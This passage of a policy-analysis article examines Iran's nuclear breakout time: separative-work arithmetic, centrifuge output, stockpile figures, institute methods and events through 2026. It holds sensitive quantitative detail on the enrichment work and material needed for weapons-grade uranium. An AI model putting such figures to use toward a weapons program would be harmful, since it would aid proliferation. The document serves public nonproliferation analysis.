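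Richard Garwin, the physicist who designed the first hydrogen bomb test, made a spreadsheet for this calculation. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* gives one result from the spreadsheet, 170.42 SWU per kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent from natural uranium with 0.4 percent tails. The formula above gives the same figure.

If the country already has uranium enriched to 60 percent and the operator leaves the tails at 20 percent, each kilogram of product needs 0.7 / 0.4, or 1.75 kg, of feed, so 27.8 kg of product needs about 49 kg. The separative work is 48.8 SWU for the product plus 17.3 for the tails minus 3.9 for the feed, or about 62 SWU.

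A plant with an output of 5,000 SWU a year would need about 13 months (5,360 / 5,000 of a year) to enrich the natural uranium. Starting from the 60 percent material, it would need four and a half days (62 / 5,000 of a year).

The difference is so large because most of the separative work comes at the start. The table divides the 5,360 SWU into stages and keeps the tails at 0.3 percent throughout, so that the stages add up to the total.

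| Stage | Feed entering the stage | Work | Share of total | Time at 5,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium to 5% | 6,062 kg | 3,816 SWU | 71% | 279 days |
| 5% to 20% | 530 kg | 1,030 SWU | 19% | 75 days |
| 20% to 60% | 126 kg | 387 SWU | 7% | 28 days |
| 60% to 90% | 42 kg | 126 SWU | 2% | 9 days |

Enrichment consists mostly of removing uranium-238. The first stage removes more than 5,500 kg of material, and the last removes 14 kg. A country that enriches its own reactor fuel to up to 5 percent uranium-235 has already done about 70 percent of the work for each kilogram of that fuel it converts to bomb material. If it has enriched the uranium to 20 percent, it has done 90 percent of the work.

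The last stage takes 126 SWU in this table and 62 in the earlier example because the two calculations treat the tails differently. In the earlier example, the operator stops at 20 percent and sets aside about 21 kg of material that still contains 4 kg of uranium-235.

### Why one stockpile can be nine bombs or ten

Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent when Israel began its strikes on June 13, 2025, according to an IAEA report described in *Iran Increased Stockpile of Near Weapons-grade Uranium Before Israeli Attack* (Liechtenstein, 2025). *IAEA says Iran's near-bomb-grade uranium stock grew before Israeli attack* (Middle East Online, 2025) reported that this was enough for ten bombs by an IAEA yardstick, while the worked example gives nine.

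The 25 kg yardstick is for uranium-235 alone, so it is equivalent to 25 / 0.6 = 41.7 kg of 60 percent material per bomb. The 440.9 kg stockpile is 10.6 times that amount, or enough for ten bombs if no uranium-235 is lost in further enrichment. The worked example uses 48.6 kg per bomb because some uranium-235 stays in the tails, which gives 440.9 / 48.6 = 9.1 bombs.

In *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026), the Princeton physicist Rob Goldston also gets nine. He calculates that enriching the whole stock to 90 percent would take 564 SWU, which is what the formula gives with 20 percent tails. He estimates that Iran had already used 55,330 SWU to make the stock, so about 99 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent was done.

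News reports often combine the two methods. Fortune (2025), for example, reported that about 42 kg of 60 percent uranium is theoretically enough for one bomb if enriched further to 90 percent. That holds only if the operator enriches until the tails are down to about 1 percent, which raises the work from 62 to 109 SWU. Ten bombs are also possible with tails of about 9 percent, at 76 SWU each, or the operator could quickly make enough material for nine bombs and then re-enrich the 20 percent tails for a tenth. The tenth would take about 340 SWU, more than five times as much as each of the others.

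So nine is the better count for a government that wants material as fast as possible, and ten for one that wants as much as possible. Both counts assume the whole stock is enriched to 60 percent, but the IAEA describes it as "up to 60 percent". If the average enrichment were 54 percent, the stock would make only seven bombs' worth with 20 percent tails.

### Output per centrifuge

Analysts agree on the formula, so their estimates differ because they use different inputs. Iran does not publish reliable figures for the output of its centrifuges, so analysts work it out from the amount of enriched uranium the centrifuges produce.

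The oldest model, the IR-1, has run long enough that estimates of its output are close. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) uses 0.8 SWU per machine a year, based on production at Natanz before 2016. An older Washington Institute analysis gives a range of 0.75 to 1. With 9,000 machines and a requirement of about 5,000 SWU, breakout from natural uranium takes six to seven months at 1 SWU per machine, but about nine months at 0.75.

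Estimates of the newer IR-6 centrifuge's enrichment capacity differ by a factor of almost two. Iran claims about 10 SWU a year per machine. Valerie Lincy and Gary Milhollin infer at least 6.6 from the amount of uranium enriched to 5 percent that two IR-6 cascades had to supply to other machines at the Fordow plant in 2022. Goldston uses later IAEA data to calculate 912 SWU a year for a cascade of 175 machines, or about 5.2 each. A plant with 3,000 IR-6 centrifuges could therefore produce one significant quantity from natural uranium in about two months by Iran's claim, just over three by Lincy and Milhollin's figure, and about four by Goldston's.

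The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) cites a news report that the United States has a cascade of IR-1 centrifuges for testing its assumptions, but notes that there is no comparable public record for the advanced centrifuges.

### Tails and the size of the stock

A country with plenty of partly enriched uranium can save time by leaving more uranium-235 in the waste, or tails. From 3.67 percent feed, the enrichment limit in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, Garwin's spreadsheet gives 63.29 SWU per kilogram of 90 percent uranium with 0.4 percent tails. Strategic Simplicity's *Coming Up Short*, a blog post that builds a simplified breakout model, uses 1.5 percent tails and gets about 40 SWU. The faster method needs about 41 kg of feed per kilogram of product instead of 27. At 5,000 SWU a year, it cuts the time to produce a significant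 quantity from just over four months to under three, but the country needs about 1,130 kg of 3.67 percent uranium instead of 760 kg.

The 2015 deal limited Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium as well as its centrifuges because a larger stockpile shortens breakout time. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) quotes a description of low-enriched uranium as "stored enrichment work". If the stock is too small for one bomb, the plant has to make up the difference by enriching natural uranium, which takes more work per kilogram of weapons-grade uranium than starting from low-enriched uranium.

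Albright and Burkhard (2020), in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, estimate that producing 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium requires about 1,250 kg of material enriched to 3.5 percent, or 900 kg at 4.5 percent. Raising a stock's enrichment by one percentage point can therefore give a country enough material to produce 25 kg, even if the stock's mass does not increase.

Those masses are of uranium hexafluoride gas, which is only about two-thirds uranium. The deal's limit of 300 kg of gas therefore allowed 202.8 kg of uranium. *Coming Up Short* starts its model of the deal with 300 kg of uranium, which gives Iran almost 100 kg more than the deal allowed. Correcting this would add nearly a month to its estimate of breakout time.

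### Installing, rearranging and filling cascades

Dividing the required enrichment work by a plant's yearly output assumes that every centrifuge runs at full output from the first day. But a plant that makes reactor fuel has cascades arranged for low enrichment. Its operators would have to rearrange the cascades and fill them with new gas, and would lose some centrifuges in the process.

*Coming Up Short* shows how much these steps can matter when a country starts with little material. Its model begins with 5,000 SWU a year of capacity and adds two cascades of about 170 centrifuges each month. After seven months, the plant has accumulated 1,000 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent. The final enrichment takes just under two more months, for a total of about nine. The post attributes the rest of the official one-year estimate to rearranging the cascades, with some acknowledged "hand-waving".

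The estimate can depend even more on which machines the country is assumed to reinstall. David Albright and Sarah Burkhard applied their method to the 2015 deal and estimated a breakout time of 12.4 months if Iran reinstalled only its stored IR-1s, and seven or eight months if it also reinstalled about 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges that the deal had put in storage. The American government's one-year estimate depended on leaving out the IR-2ms.

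Albright and Burkhard also allow about two-thirds of a month for setup, during which the plant enriches nothing. This adds 5 percent to the 13 months in the natural-uranium example. In the 60 percent example, it adds 20 days to four and a half days of enrichment, so doubling the number of centrifuges would shorten the total by only about two days.

If a tenth of the centrifuges failed at the start and no one replaced them, every enrichment time would rise by about 11 percent. Albright and Burkhard report that the IR-2m appears to break less often than the IR-1, so the allowance for breakage should shrink as Iran replaces its older machines.

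### How much uranium counts as one bomb

Separative work is proportional to the amount of product, so halving the quantity assumed for one bomb halves the enrichment time. Analysts use at least three quantities. A strict reading of the IAEA's benchmark gives 27.8 kg of 90 percent enriched uranium. Albright and Burkhard use 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, as does a diplomat quoted in The News International's *Iran has enough uranium near weapons-grade for a bomb*. Lincy and Milhollin use 20 kg and assume that 16 kg would remain after losses in making the metal parts.

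Lincy and Milhollin base the 16 kg figure on a weapon design that circulated on the nuclear black market and was accessible to Iran. They add that some experts think 7 kg could be enough for a weapon with a lower yield. If so, a significant quantity is far more than a bomb needs, and a country could have enough material for its first bomb well before the official calculation indicates.

The IAEA's significant quantity is a guideline for planning inspections, so changing it would change the inspectors' workload. George Moore explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025) that halving the figure for plutonium from 8 kg to 4 kg, the amount the US Department of Energy uses, would require inspections about twice as often. The IAEA is short of money, which makes any change politically difficult, so the number has stayed in use for reasons that have little to do with how much material a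 bomb needs.

The Arms Control Association argues that 25 kg is about right for Iran, or even too low, because a country that has never built a bomb would waste material. That is plausible for a first attempt, but it is a guess, and a cautious estimate of warning time should not depend on Iranian engineers being wasteful. Albright describes 25 kg as conservative. It is conservative about what Iran could build with a given stock, but it also lengthens the estimated breakout time, which makes it less cautious for planning a response.

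The table shows the two worked examples with one input changed at a time. The plant produces 5,000 SWU a year unless a row gives a different output.

| Change | From natural uranium | From 60% uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example: 27.8 kg, tails of 0.3% and 20% | 12.9 months | 4.5 days |
| Centrifuges produce a quarter less | 17.2 months | 6.1 days |
| Tails of 0.4% (natural feed) or 1% (60% feed) | 11.4 months | 8.0 days |
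| 25 kg of 90% uranium | 11.6 months | 4.1 days |
| 20 kg of 90% uranium | 9.3 months | 3.3 days |
| "60%" stock averages 54% | No change | 5.3 days |
| Two-thirds of a month to set up | 13.5 months | 25 days |

If a program starts from natural uranium, the breakout estimate depends most on the quantity of uranium needed per bomb and the output of the centrifuges. If it starts from 60 percent enriched uranium, changing any assumption other than the set-up time moves the estimate by less than four days.

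### Two institutes, two methods

Albright's Institute for Science and International Security and the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control both use the IAEA's reports on Iran's uranium stocks and centrifuges, but to answer slightly different questions. The Wisconsin Project publishes Lincy and Milhollin's work on its Iran Watch website.

| | Institute for Science and International Security | Wisconsin Project |
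|---|---|---|
| Main question | Time to the first 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium | Time to fuel at least five weapons |
| Description of the result | "Realistic minimum" | "Minimum theoretical time" |
| Material per weapon | 25 kg | 20 kg |
| Separative work | Formula, adjusted upward using computer simulations | Formula, using the calculator of Urenco, a European enrichment company |
| Enrichment of the stock | 3.5% and 4.5% as two cases for low-enriched uranium | A tenth below the IAEA's "up to" figure |
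| Output of an IR-2m | About 3.6 SWU a year | 4 SWU a year |
| Set-up and breakage | Included | Not included |

The upward adjustment is the main difference. The standard formula describes an ideal cascade, in which operators never mix streams of gas with different enrichments. Mixing undoes some of the separation. Albright and Burkhard argue that Iran's cascades are so far from ideal that the unadjusted formula seriously underestimates the country's breakout time. They base their adjustment on simulations by centrifuge experts at the University of Virginia. The simulations modeled enrichment from natural uranium to 3.5, 20, 60 and finally about 90 percent, a four-step process that Iran got from A. Q. Khan's program in Pakistan.

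Applying both methods to the same hypothetical plant shows the size of the adjustment. Albright and Burkhard estimate that a secret plant with 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges and enough 4.5 percent enriched uranium would need 2.7 months to make 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium. By Iran Watch's figures, producing fuel for one weapon from similar feed takes about 1,200 SWU. At 4 SWU per machine per year, the same plant would produce it in 1.2 months.

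The institute's inputs also give 1.2 months in the unadjusted formula, because its larger quantity per bomb and lower output per machine happen to offset its higher tails. The difference, a factor of more than two, comes from the adjustment.

Lincy and Milhollin allow for practical problems less formally, by rounding up. They assume that each weapon takes 96 SWU and that Iran's two main plants could together do about 130 SWU a day in May 2025. At that rate, five weapons would take less than four days, but they report "about one week" and say the real time would probably be longer. It is less clear why they estimate that Iran's 408.6 kg of 60 percent uranium would be enough for up to eight weapons. At their own figure of 33.6 kg per weapon, it would be enough for 12, the number in Iran Watch's later analysis of the same stock.

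The institute's 2020 estimates gave the time needed to make a first bomb's worth of material, but Albright, Faragasso and Stricker (2024), in *Analysis of August 2024 IAEA Iran Verification Report*, list how many bombs' worth Iran could make by the end of each month. They found nine in the first month and only three more in the second. Most of that slowdown probably comes from using the most highly enriched material first, as in the worked example, where the tenth bomb took over five times as much work as each of the others.

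The institute's method is more realistic for a country that starts with low-enriched uranium, because the inefficiencies it models would affect almost all of the work. But no one has been able to test either method on an actual breakout because, as Lincy and Milhollin point out, no country has ever diverted inspected material and rushed to make weapons. The institute's estimate of 12.4 months for the 2015 deal is close to the American government's estimate of 12, but both were calculations, and both left out the stored IR-2m centrifuges.

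Breakout estimates can also differ in their end point. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Underestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon* examines an Iranian study that timed all the steps of making a weapon. The institute used the study's data, corrected what it considered mistakes, and estimated that enrichment alone would take two to three months.

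### The plutonium route

Separative work does not apply to plutonium, so an analyst instead adds up the time needed to irradiate the fuel, let it cool, separate the plutonium and turn it into metal. In one example from the IAEA, a state diverts declared used fuel, reprocesses it secretly at a declared plant, and makes the metal at a secret site.

The amount of plutonium in the fuel depends mainly on how much heat the reactor has produced. A common rule of thumb for reactors that run on natural uranium is about one gram of plutonium per megawatt of heat per day. At that rate, a 25-megawatt reactor would need about 320 days at full power to make 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity, or about 160 days to make the 4 kg used by the US Department of Energy. The Arms Control Association also uses 4 kg but attributes that figure to the IAEA.

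A country that already has used fuel can skip the first step, and the estimate then depends on how fast it can reprocess that fuel. Used fuel from ordinary power reactors is roughly 1 percent plutonium, so about 800 kg of it contains 8 kg, or one significant quantity. Friess and colleagues list a design capacity of 800 tonnes of fuel a year for Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, which had not yet opened. At that rate, the plant would process one significant quantity in about nine hours, while a small laboratory could take years.

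For Iran, the plutonium route has been much slower than enrichment. Under the 2015 deal, Iran was to modify its unfinished reactor at Arak so that it would make less than a kilogram of weapons-usable plutonium a year, so 8 kg would have taken over eight years. Iran also had no plant for separating plutonium from used fuel. Estimates of Iran's breakout time therefore cover only uranium.

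## Breakout estimates for Iran from the 2015 deal to late 2026

American officials' estimate of Iran's breakout time fell from at least a year under the 2015 deal to as little as one week by March 2022. Since June 2025, inspectors have not seen the uranium or the centrifuges that any estimate depends on, and published figures range from days to years. Two of the estimates in the table use a different end point, so they are not breakout times.

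| Date | Who made the estimate | Time | End point | Main reason for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | American officials | 2–3 months | Uranium for one bomb | Large stock of low-enriched uranium, many centrifuges |
| 2015 | American officials | At least 1 year | Uranium for one bomb | The deal limited both |
| March 2022 | A State Department official | As little as 1 week | Uranium for one bomb | Stock enriched to 60% |
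| September 2023 | Institute for Science and International Security | 12 days | Uranium for one bomb | Same kind of stock, different method |
| May 2025 | Defense Intelligence Agency | Probably under 1 week | Uranium for one bomb | Larger stock, more centrifuges |
| August 2025 | Iran Watch | 15 days to over 4 years | Uranium for five bombs | Surviving stock and centrifuges unknown |
| February 2026 | American envoy | About 1 week | Uranium for one bomb | Plausible only with a working plant |
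| May 2026 | American intelligence agencies | 9–12 months | Finished weapon | Includes the weapon work |

### Checking the one-year target

The deal allowed Iran to enrich with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest model, and to keep 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at 3.67 percent, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. At 0.8 SWU per machine, the centrifuges would produce about 4,050 SWU a year. With tails of 0.3 percent throughout, the formula gives the breakout time in three steps:

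1. Producing a significant quantity from natural uranium takes 5,360 SWU.
2. Iran had already done about 940 SWU of that work when it enriched the 203 kg to 3.67 percent, so 4,420 SWU remain.
3. At 4,050 SWU a year, the remaining work takes about 13 months.

This only just agrees with the official estimate of at least a year. The time would fall to eleven and a half months if Iran needed 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium instead of 27.8 kg, and to about nine months if each IR-1 also produced 1 SWU a year.

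The breakout target also required limits on both centrifuges and the uranium stockpile. If the deal had limited only the centrifuges, Iran could have accumulated 740 kg of uranium at 3.67 percent, enough to make one bomb's worth without using any natural uranium. The remaining enrichment would have required about 1,920 SWU and taken less than six months. If the deal had limited only the stockpile and Iran had run twice as many IR-1s, breakout would have taken about six and a half months.

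The calculation ignores reinstalled centrifuges, which would shorten breakout time, and the inefficiency of Iran's cascades, which would lengthen it. Albright and Burkhard's estimate of 12.4 months, which accounts for both, is close to the calculated result.

The choice of one year was political as well as technical. Jon Wolfsthal, an Obama administration official, wrote that the year was meant to give other countries enough time to respond, according to the Congressional Research Service. A State Department official told the service that the timeline was also "helpful in explaining the deal and selling it politically". The one-year minimum was temporary, because the limits on enrichment capacity and stock were due to start expiring in January 2026.

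### From a year to a week

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, and from July 2019 the IAEA verified that Iran was exceeding the deal's limits. Iran installed more advanced centrifuges and enriched some of its uranium to 60 percent.

The higher enrichment of Iran's stock alone is enough to explain the fall in breakout time from a year to a week. Turning 60 percent uranium into one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium takes as little as 62 SWU, which the 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges allowed under the deal could supply in under six days. Iran's newer centrifuges helped it make the 60 percent uranium sooner, but once it had enough for one bomb, it did not need them to finish enriching it within a week.

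Iran's experience with advanced centrifuges limited what a renewed deal could achieve. State Department officials said that a return to the 2015 limits would lengthen Iran's breakout time, but that it would stay below a year. Iran had learned to run more sophisticated centrifuges and could install those instead of IR-1s in a breakout. Engineers would keep that knowledge even if inspectors sealed the machines in storage and confirmed that the enriched uranium had left the country.

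In September 2023, the Institute for Science and International Security estimated Iran's breakout time at 12 days. *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (Bernard, 2023) reported that the estimate had fallen to this level even though Iran had slowed its production of highly enriched uranium and diluted some of its stock. This makes sense because slower production still adds to the stock, and dilution hardly delays a first bomb as long as enough 60 percent uranium is left to make it.

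Twelve days is longer than the official estimate of a week from 18 months earlier, but this doesn't mean that Iran had moved further from a bomb, because the two estimates come from different organizations with different methods. In 2020 the institute allowed two-thirds of a month for setting up the cascades alone, so it must have shortened or dropped that allowance to reach twelve days in 2023, perhaps because Iran already had cascades producing 60 percent uranium.

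After that, the breakout estimate could hardly get shorter, but the growing stock increased the number of bombs Iran could potentially make. The News International's *Iran's nuclear mystery* cites a Washington Post article, apparently from April 2024, according to which Iran could make weapons-grade fuel for at least three bombs in a few days to a few weeks. In November 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said Iran's stock would be enough for "more than a dozen" weapons if Iran enriched it further.

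In May 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency still estimated Iran's breakout time at about a week or less. At the 130 SWU a day that Lincy and Milhollin estimate for Iran's two main plants, the 62 SWU of enrichment needed would have taken about half a day. Most of the official week must therefore have been an allowance for other steps, such as rearranging cascades and feeding them with gas, or a cautious way to describe a very short time.

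Breakout time also did not reflect how fast Iran was adding material. According to Iran Watch, Iran had 408.6 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent on May 17, 2025. The IAEA estimated that it had 440.9 kg on June 13, when Israel began its strikes. At that pace, Iran was adding enough for another bomb every five or six weeks. Some of the increase probably came from further enriching its 20 percent uranium, since that stock fell from 274.5 kg to 184.1 kg over the same period.

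### The strikes of June 2025

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days. According to The Korea Times' *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, the strikes destroyed the above-ground enrichment plant at Natanz and at least badly damaged the other two known to be operating, one also at Natanz and one at Fordow. This made every earlier estimate of breakout time obsolete, because each assumed Iran would use those plants.

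American and Israeli officials disagreed about how far the strikes had set back Iran's nuclear program. A preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked to the press within days, put the delay at a few months. The Israel Atomic Energy Commission estimated many years, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. They may have been estimating different things, since rebuilding a plant like Fordow, deep inside a mountain, could take years, while enriching a surviving stock in a small new plant might take months.

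Independent analysts also disagreed, mainly about how many centrifuges survived. In September 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security concluded that the strikes had "destroyed or made inoperative" all of the nearly 22,000 centrifuges at the three sites. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reported that the institute saw "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants.

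Iran Watch was less certain. It estimated that about 18,000 centrifuges were running in late May 2025 and that another 3,930 advanced machines were installed but idle. A sudden loss of power or a strong vibration can wreck a spinning centrifuge, but an idle one is less vulnerable. If Iran salvaged three-quarters of the idle machines, it would have nearly enough for a plant the size of Fordow. Only an inspection of the damaged halls could show which view is right.

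Iran might also have centrifuges that inspectors never saw, since the IAEA has not monitored its production of them since early 2021. Iran Watch calculates that if Iran had made 10 percent more advanced centrifuges over the next four years than it installed, it would have about 1,330 in storage. The 10 percent is an assumption, so the estimate is not evidence of a hidden stock.

### Scenarios for a secret plant

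Iran Watch considered it impossible to predict how long Iran would need after the strikes. In August 2025 it instead calculated how long several possible secret plants, using different starting materials, would take to enrich enough uranium for five weapons, the number Iran had planned in its weapons program before 2004. In this method, enrichment time is proportional to the number of weapons, so dividing by five gives the breakout time for one bomb.

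| Centrifuges in the plant | From 60% uranium: one bomb / five | From 5% uranium: one bomb / five | From natural uranium: one bomb / five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,132 | 3 / 15 days | 31 / 153 days | 99 / 496 days |
| 1,566 | 6 / 29 days | 61 / 305 days | 198 / 992 days |
| 1,044 | 9 / 45 days | 95 / 473 days | 307 / 1,535 days |

The 1,330 centrifuges that Iran might have hidden would be enough for the smallest plant, and half of its idle ones would be enough for the middle-sized one. A plant of about 1,000 machines would need only as much floor space as two and a half basketball courts, so it would be easier to hide than Fordow.

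Breakout time depends far more on the enrichment of the starting material than on the number of centrifuges. Tripling the number of centrifuges cuts the time to a third, while starting from 60 percent enriched instead of natural uranium cuts it by a factor of about 35. The amount of surviving material has little effect unless it is very small. Half of the 60 percent stock would still be enough for five weapons, and the times in the table would not change.

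These times all underestimate how long Iran would need after deciding to break out, because Iran Watch left out the time needed to build the plant and install the centrifuges. The omission matters most for natural uranium, because Iran would first have to convert it to gas, and the strikes badly damaged the only declared conversion plant, at Isfahan. Iran Watch also assumes 20 kg of weapons-grade uranium per bomb, and using the IAEA's significant quantity instead would lengthen every time by about 40 percent.

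### One week and nine months

In February 2026, shortly before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, the American envoy Steve Witkoff said that Iran was about a week from having material for a bomb. In May, American intelligence agencies still estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a finished weapon, according to Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme* (2026). The two estimates are compatible because Witkoff's covered only the material.

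Witkoff's one-week breakout estimate is still doubtful. To do 62 SWU in seven days, Iran would need about 800 IR-2m or 490 IR-6 centrifuges already running, and access to its 60 percent uranium. There is no public evidence that it had such a plant. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, testified in March 2026 that Iran had not resumed enriching uranium, and by October not even Israel was claiming that it had. One week would make sense as the time Iran would need once a plant was ready, or as a repeat of the estimate from before the strikes.

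The estimate of nine months to a year is hard to break down by task. Before June 2025, the agencies estimated three to six months, of which enrichment would have taken at most a week. Reuters' sources did not say which tasks account for the added months. Those tasks may include recovering the uranium, building a new enrichment plant, and replacing the facilities at Isfahan where Iran had planned to turn uranium into metal.

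The sources also said that the estimate had barely changed after two months of war in 2026. Most of the new strikes hit conventional military targets. The nuclear sites they hit included a heavy water plant, a plant for making yellowcake (uranium concentrate) and a centrifuge factory, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026). Iran would need heavy water for a plutonium program and yellowcake to start enriching from natural uranium. It would not need either to make a bomb from its stock of 60 percent enriched uranium, so damage to those two plants slows only the slower routes to a bomb. Reuters similarly concluded that a much longer delay may require destroying or removing the stock.

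The institute put more emphasis on the damage to weaponization. Vilches Arguello reported in *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* that the institute found strikes had severely damaged critical facilities and killed people central to the work. Both assessments could be right, because destroying a building delays the first bomb only if the work done there is on the critical path and Iran cannot do it elsewhere. But the agencies have not published their reasoning, so outsiders can't check whether they judged the lost staff and buildings to be replaceable or gave them too little weight.

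### What inspectors could confirm by late 2026

On November 13, 2026, the IAEA sent its member states a confidential report that gave no current figure for any of the main inputs to a breakout estimate. The agency still uses its estimate of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, from the day the strikes began. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in March that a little over 200 kg was probably in the tunnels at Isfahan and some was at Natanz. The strikes will have destroyed part of the stock, according to The Korea Times, but no one outside Iran can say how much.

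Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* reports that the IAEA also can't verify the location of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. This stock matters because, in the middle column of Iran Watch's scenarios, a secret plant could still produce a bomb's worth in one to three months if Iran lost its 60 percent uranium but kept most of the rest.

The IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuges after the 2015 deal collapsed, and it does not know how many Iran has or where they are. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing that morning. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the same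 tunnels as much of the uranium enriched to 60 percent. If it has working centrifuges, Iran might not need to build a secret plant.

The IAEA therefore "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. This statement reflects missing evidence, and the Iranian news site Tabnak, which published a Persian version of the report as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, pointed out that it does not prove that Iran moved any material toward a weapon.

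Satellite images can replace some of the lost access. In February 2026, the agency saw regular vehicle traffic around the entrances to the Isfahan tunnels, though images can't show what the vehicles carried. Grossi said in October that he saw no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the bombed sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. But Ynet's *איראן נחנקת מהמצור הכלכלי, מחיר הלחם נוסק* mentions a CNN report that Iran had sped up building in 2026 at Pickaxe Mountain, a deep site near Natanz. On November 27, President Trump said that any new strike would hit that mountain.

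Inspectors visited the Bushehr power reactor in September and October, but Iran refused them access everywhere else, citing American threats to attack its nuclear sites again. At the IAEA's board on November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran may also see some advantage in the uncertainty. *Irans Nukleardoktrin im Wandel* (Zamirirad, 2026) describes a shift in its nuclear doctrine from calculated latency to calculated ambiguity.

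### Estimating without inspections

Until June 2025, analysts mostly disagreed about method. They used the same figures for uranium stocks and centrifuges from the IAEA's quarterly reports, and readers could repeat their calculations. Since then they have disagreed about facts, such as how many idle centrifuges survived. More careful modeling can't resolve these disputes, and a precise figure such as "12 days" would now mainly reflect the analyst's assumptions.

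The breakout estimate for a first bomb depends on whether Iran can reach about 49 kg of its 60 percent uranium, roughly a ninth of its old stock, and feed it into working centrifuges. That amount is enough for a quick breakout, so the estimate is the same whether Iran still has 440 kg or only 200 kg. The total affects how many bombs could follow, and 200 kg would be enough for about four if Iran enriched it the quick way.

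Averaging the scenarios would not give a useful figure. Suppose an analyst thought a plant of 1,044 centrifuges was equally likely to start from 60 percent enriched uranium, which would take nine days, or from natural uranium, which would take ten months. The average breakout time would be 158 days, about five months, which is far from both. A government that wanted to respond in time would have to prepare for the nine-day case or find out which case it faced.

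Iran Watch did not say how likely its scenarios were, and a range from three days to ten months can't serve as a negotiating target as the one-year figure did in 2015. But the range can help identify the most useful inspections. If inspectors found and sealed all of the uranium enriched to 60 percent, the shortest breakout time in Iran Watch's scenarios would rise from three days to about a month. If they also accounted for the less enriched uranium, it would rise to more than three months. An accurate count of centrifuges would narrow the range much less, unless it showed that Iran had almost none left.

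According to Israel National News' *Israeli Assessment*, Israeli defense officials cautiously judged in November 2026 that the threat from Iran was still taking shape and that they could wait several months before acting, though a significant change could shorten that time. This judgment about how long Israel can safely wait relies on Israeli intelligence noticing such a change soon enough.

Diluting the stock would lengthen breakout time even if nobody ever found the missing centrifuges. In June 2026, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum agreeing that a final deal would settle the future of the enriched uranium, including by diluting it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Diluting Iran's 60 percent uranium to 3.67 percent would raise the work needed for a first bomb from 62 SWU to about 1,100, even if Iran left 1.5 percent uranium-235 in the tails to save time.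 Enrichment would then take about 18 times as long in a secret plant of any size. Trump declared the memorandum over on July 8, three weeks after he signed it.

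## What breakout estimates leave out

Even if inspectors returned to Iran and counted all its centrifuges and uranium, a breakout estimate would measure only how fast Iran could enrich that uranium in those machines. Whether Iran got a bomb, and whether anyone could stop it, would also depend on what happened outside the enrichment plants. Analysts who use breakout estimates know this and have reasonable replies to most of the criticisms.

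### Weaponization

American estimates of how long weaponization would take Iran have varied, and officials rarely explain why. According to the Congressional Research Service, the one-year estimate from April 2022 allowed for gaps in Iran's knowledge and assumed the "fastest reasonable path" to closing them. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, testified that Iran would need "several months" but did not give his assumptions. Albright's estimate of six months or less for a crude device is closer to Milley's.

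A country can do much of the work on the weapon itself before it enriches any uranium to weapons grade. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* reports that around March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence agencies detected Iranian scientists working on computer models, explosives and metallurgy that could help in building a weapon. American officials said this could "shrink the knowledge gap", but they did not think Iran had decided to build a bomb. By July they had dropped their usual statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. Breakout time was already about a week and hardly changed, but the time to a finished weapon may have fallen by months.

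Defenders of breakout estimates reply that inspectors can measure enrichment, while a small team can do weapons research in an ordinary laboratory and claim it has another purpose. The Congressional Research Service describes breakout time as an unclassified "proxy measure" that gave negotiators a way to structure limits on enrichment. A country also can't finish a bomb before it has the fissile material, so breakout time is usually a minimum, and the bomb will take longer if weapon work remains.

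Iran could have used its 60 percent enriched uranium directly in a crude device, without enriching it to weapons grade. For this reason, Albright, Burkhard and colleagues wrote in *The Iran Threat Geiger Counter* in April 2025 that Iran's breakout time had been zero since 2022. But they also estimated that Iran would need just under a week to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

A breakout estimate gives a minimum time, and treating it as a forecast exaggerates the danger. Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60 percent for about ten weapons, but Scientific American quotes Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation researcher, as saying after the 2026 war began that there was "no evidence that Iran was close to a nuclear weapon".

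### Covert plants

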